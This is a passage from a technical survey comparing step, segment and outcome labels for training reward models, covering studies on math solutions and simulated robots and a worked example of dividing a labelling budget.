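Step labels were barely better than outcome labels for choosing solutions. The last column is based on 200 solutions per row, so the gap between 4.4% and 3.5% is about two solutions.

The outcome-trained model had learned much of what the step labels contained. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels on 85% of steps, but with outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the final answer. They warn that the result may not carry over to other subjects, because in mathematics wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

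In 2023, Lightman and colleagues found a clear advantage for step labels on harder problems. They built their data set, PRM800K, in two phases. In the first, which produced about 5% of the data, labellers judged several alternative next steps at every point in a solution, and spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. In the main phase, labellers read complete solutions and stopped at the first wrong step. Before each of ten rounds, the researchers retrained their process reward model and used it to pick *convincing* wrong solutions, which had high scores but wrong final answers. As a result, only 14% of the solutions in the data set are correct, although 73% of the steps are.

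They tested reward models by *best-of-N* selection, in which the reward model picks one of N solutions and a program checks its answer. The step-trained model picked a solution with the correct answer for 78.2% of 500 competition problems, choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

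However, the two models had different training data. The outcome-trained one had about ten times as many solutions, but nobody had chosen them for being convincing. For a fairer test, the researchers trained small models on identical solutions and used the large process reward model to label the solutions. Training on step labels still gave better results at every data size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The two kinds of label contain the same information for correct solutions, so the advantage must come from step labels showing where the mistake is in incorrect ones. But these labels came from a model, and may have been easier for a similar model to learn than human labels.

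In the same setting, labelling convincing solutions worked as well as labelling about 2.6 times as many randomly chosen ones. A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions selected for labelling, 80% were the most convincing ones with wrong answers, and the rest were the most convincing of those that remained. Retraining the small model along the way made the process unstable and didn't improve the results.

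Lightman and colleagues think the two studies are consistent, because they also found that a few step labels performed about as well as many outcome labels, and that step labels performed better only when there were more of them.

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 mostly show a smaller advantage for step labels. Jia, Fang and colleagues located mistakes almost as well with one label per solution as with step labels, although Makhija and colleagues found a wider gap. Newer models can also detect many mistakes before any training on labels, so they probably need less information from the labels. Step labels should therefore help most where the base model cannot already judge whether a step is correct.

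### Segment scores for simulated robots

Tang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, studied agents that receive one score per segment. They call each segment a bag, which can be anything from a single step to a whole episode. Some tasks already come divided into such segments. For example, Gao, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning with Bagged Decision Times*, describe an app that suggests physical activity several times a day. Together, the day's suggestions affect one outcome, the user's commitment to being active that day.

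In Tang and colleagues' main experiments, a program scored each segment by adding up its true step rewards, so no people labeled the segments. The tasks involved controlling simulated robots in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Their network predicts a reward for each step and is trained to make these rewards add up to the segment's score. It uses both earlier and later steps in the segment, and also learns to predict the next state.

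Agents trained on the predicted rewards did better than those trained with six other methods, whether the labels covered segments of 5 to 500 steps or whole episodes. With short segments, they came close to agents trained on the true rewards. The other methods generally got worse as segments grew longer. In a further test, segment lengths varied, and segments could overlap or leave some steps without a label. The table gives average scores for two of the robots. Equal shares and random subsets are methods from the section on additive rewards.

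| Robot | Segment length | Equal shares | Random subsets | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 25–200 | 369 | 2,272 | 5,123 |
| Ant | 100–200 | 369 | 1,324 | 5,168 |
| Walker | 25–200 | 4,145 | 3,537 | 4,983 |
| Walker | 100–200 | 4,179 | 331 | 5,202 |

Fitting random subsets did much worse with the longer segments and wider gaps, but the new method did not. So a good network can make up for some of the information lost with long segments.

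But these tests fixed the agent's experience at a million steps, so shorter segments needed more labels. Five-step segments require 200,000 labels, whereas 1,000-step episodes require 1,000. The results therefore don't show whether a labeller with limited time should score segments or episodes.

There is also little evidence about step rewards. In one episode of a hopping robot, divided into 100-step segments, the predicted rewards rose and fell with the true ones. The agents' scores are weaker evidence, because Tang and colleagues prove that the best policy is the same however each segment's total reward is divided among its steps.

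### Segment rewards without segment labels

A model can also assign rewards to segments when people have judged only whole responses. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, using human preferences between two responses. They chose segments over single tokens because a token is often only part of a word and has little meaning of its own.

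A new segment begins wherever a language model is very uncertain about the next token, as measured by the entropy of its predictions. The reward model scores each segment, and training fits the average of each response's segment scores to people's preferences. During reinforcement learning, every token in a segment receives an equal share of the segment's score. On three standard benchmarks, the resulting language models were competitive with models trained on whole-response or token-level rewards.

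This method adds no labels, so it cannot separate steps that the preferences don't distinguish. It limits the possible explanations by giving all tokens in a segment the same reward, which helps only if the segment boundaries are in the right places.

The method also fits the average of the segment scores to preferences but trains the language model on their sum. Adding a positive constant to every segment's score would not change the predicted preferences, but it would reward longer responses. Yin and colleagues remove any such constant by subtracting the typical score at each relative position in a response. Adding segments that score above the typical level can still increase a response's total reward.

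### What segment labels cost

Step labels need not take much longer to produce than outcome labels. Lightman and colleagues point out that, without an answer key, a labeler already has to look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct. With an answer key, a program can label the outcome with almost no human effort, so step labels take far more work by comparison. Someone watching a complete robot episode on video can probably score its parts along the way with little extra effort, whereas someone given an isolated segment first has to work out what was happening.

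Segment labels can also be easier to give. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) cites evidence that people struggle to compare long texts reliably when each contains several kinds of fault. Annotators who mark where each fault occurs and what kind it is don't have to weigh the faults against one another.

People still disagree about whether single steps are correct, especially when the final answer is right. Uesato and colleagues gave 91 candidate labellers a qualifying test, which only 21 passed, and later discarded the labels of four of those. After this filtering, two labellers agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time.

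For solutions with correct answers, the two labellers agreed 87% of the time on whether all the steps were right. But most of these solutions are sound, so chance alone would produce about 80% agreement. The step-trained model's 3.5% in the table above would be 0.5% if both labellers had to see an error and 6.5% if one were enough. Outcome labels miss subtle errors in solutions with correct answers, and human step labels are also least reliable for these errors.

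A labeller who sees only a segment also cannot see what comes after it. Emadi notes that a proof step can look irregular but turn out to be valid. Uesato and colleagues defined a major mistake partly as a step that must be undone before the solution can succeed, so the labeller has to look ahead to identify one.

Knowing what comes next could even make the kitchen robot's label worse. A person who knows that the robot will wipe the floor may score the spill as −1 instead of −3, which would undo the separation the cut was meant to achieve. The instructions therefore have to state whether to judge the segment by itself or by its effect on the whole episode.

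Segment borders chosen by a model can also fail to separate tied steps, because tied steps tend to be predictable from one another. If the robot always wipes after a spill, a model that starts new segments at surprising moments will put the spill and the wipe in the same segment, and a label on that segment would leave them tied. A person looking for the tie would cut between them.

### Dividing a fixed budget

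Suppose a developer can collect at most B judgements and wants to predict the return of a new policy. In every recorded episode, the kitchen robot spills once and wipes once, and the rewards of its other steps are known. The new policy leaves the spill on the floor in a fraction q of its episodes and otherwise behaves like the old one.

Predicting its return takes two numbers. Labels on $n_e$ episodes measure the combined reward of a spill and a wipe, and labels on $n_s$ segments that end between them measure the reward of the spill. If each label has a typical random error of one point, the squared standard error of the prediction is

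$$\frac{(1-q)^2}{n_e} + \frac{q^2}{n_s}.$$

If a segment label costs c times as much as an episode label, so that $n_e + c\,n_s = B$, the error is smallest when

$$\frac{n_s}{n_e} = \frac{q}{(1-q)\sqrt{c}}.$$

When the two kinds of label cost the same, the developer should spend a fraction q of the budget on segments. With 500 judgements and q = 0.1, that is 450 episode labels and 50 segment labels, which give a standard error of 0.045. If a segment label costs four times as much as an episode label, the best split of the same budget is about 408 episodes and 23 segments, and the standard error rises only to 0.049.

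If people labelled only whole episodes, the labels would not determine the spill's reward. The smallest-norm solution sets it to −1 instead of −3, so the prediction would be off by 0.2 points no matter how many episodes people labelled.

The best way to split the budget depends on the goal. If the costs are equal, spending about 59% of the budget on segments gives the most accurate estimates of the rewards of the spill and the wipe themselves.

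In practice, the developer first has to find the ties:

1. Label whole episodes and fit the step rewards. With few step types, the count vectors show which combinations remain undetermined. With a neural network, look for steps whose rewards differ between training runs.
2. Give priority to ties that the new policy breaks most often. A tie that no policy will break doesn't matter for training.
3. Ask for labels on segments that end between the tied steps, and vary the borders across episodes.
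4. If one bad step spoils the episode and nothing repairs it, judge prefixes of a failed episode instead, halving the range each time. Six judgements are enough to find the first mistake among 50 steps, if the labeller makes no errors.

Some evidence supports mixing step and outcome labels. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, so they took their outcome-trained model, which had learned from 96 solutions per problem, and trained it further on those labels. The resulting model was at least as good as the outcome-trained one, but the experiment doesn't show how much each kind of label contributed. Gan, Zhou and colleagues also got good results from mixing the two.

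The 2.6-fold gain from labelling convincing wrong solutions shows that the choice of what to label can matter as much as the number of labels. But that method selected wrong solutions that the reward model scored highly. None of these experiments chose segments because they separated tied steps, so the argument for doing so is based only on the algebra. A small pilot could test it by collecting 50 judgements on cuts between tied steps and 50 on random cuts, then checking which set of labels better predicts new segment scores.
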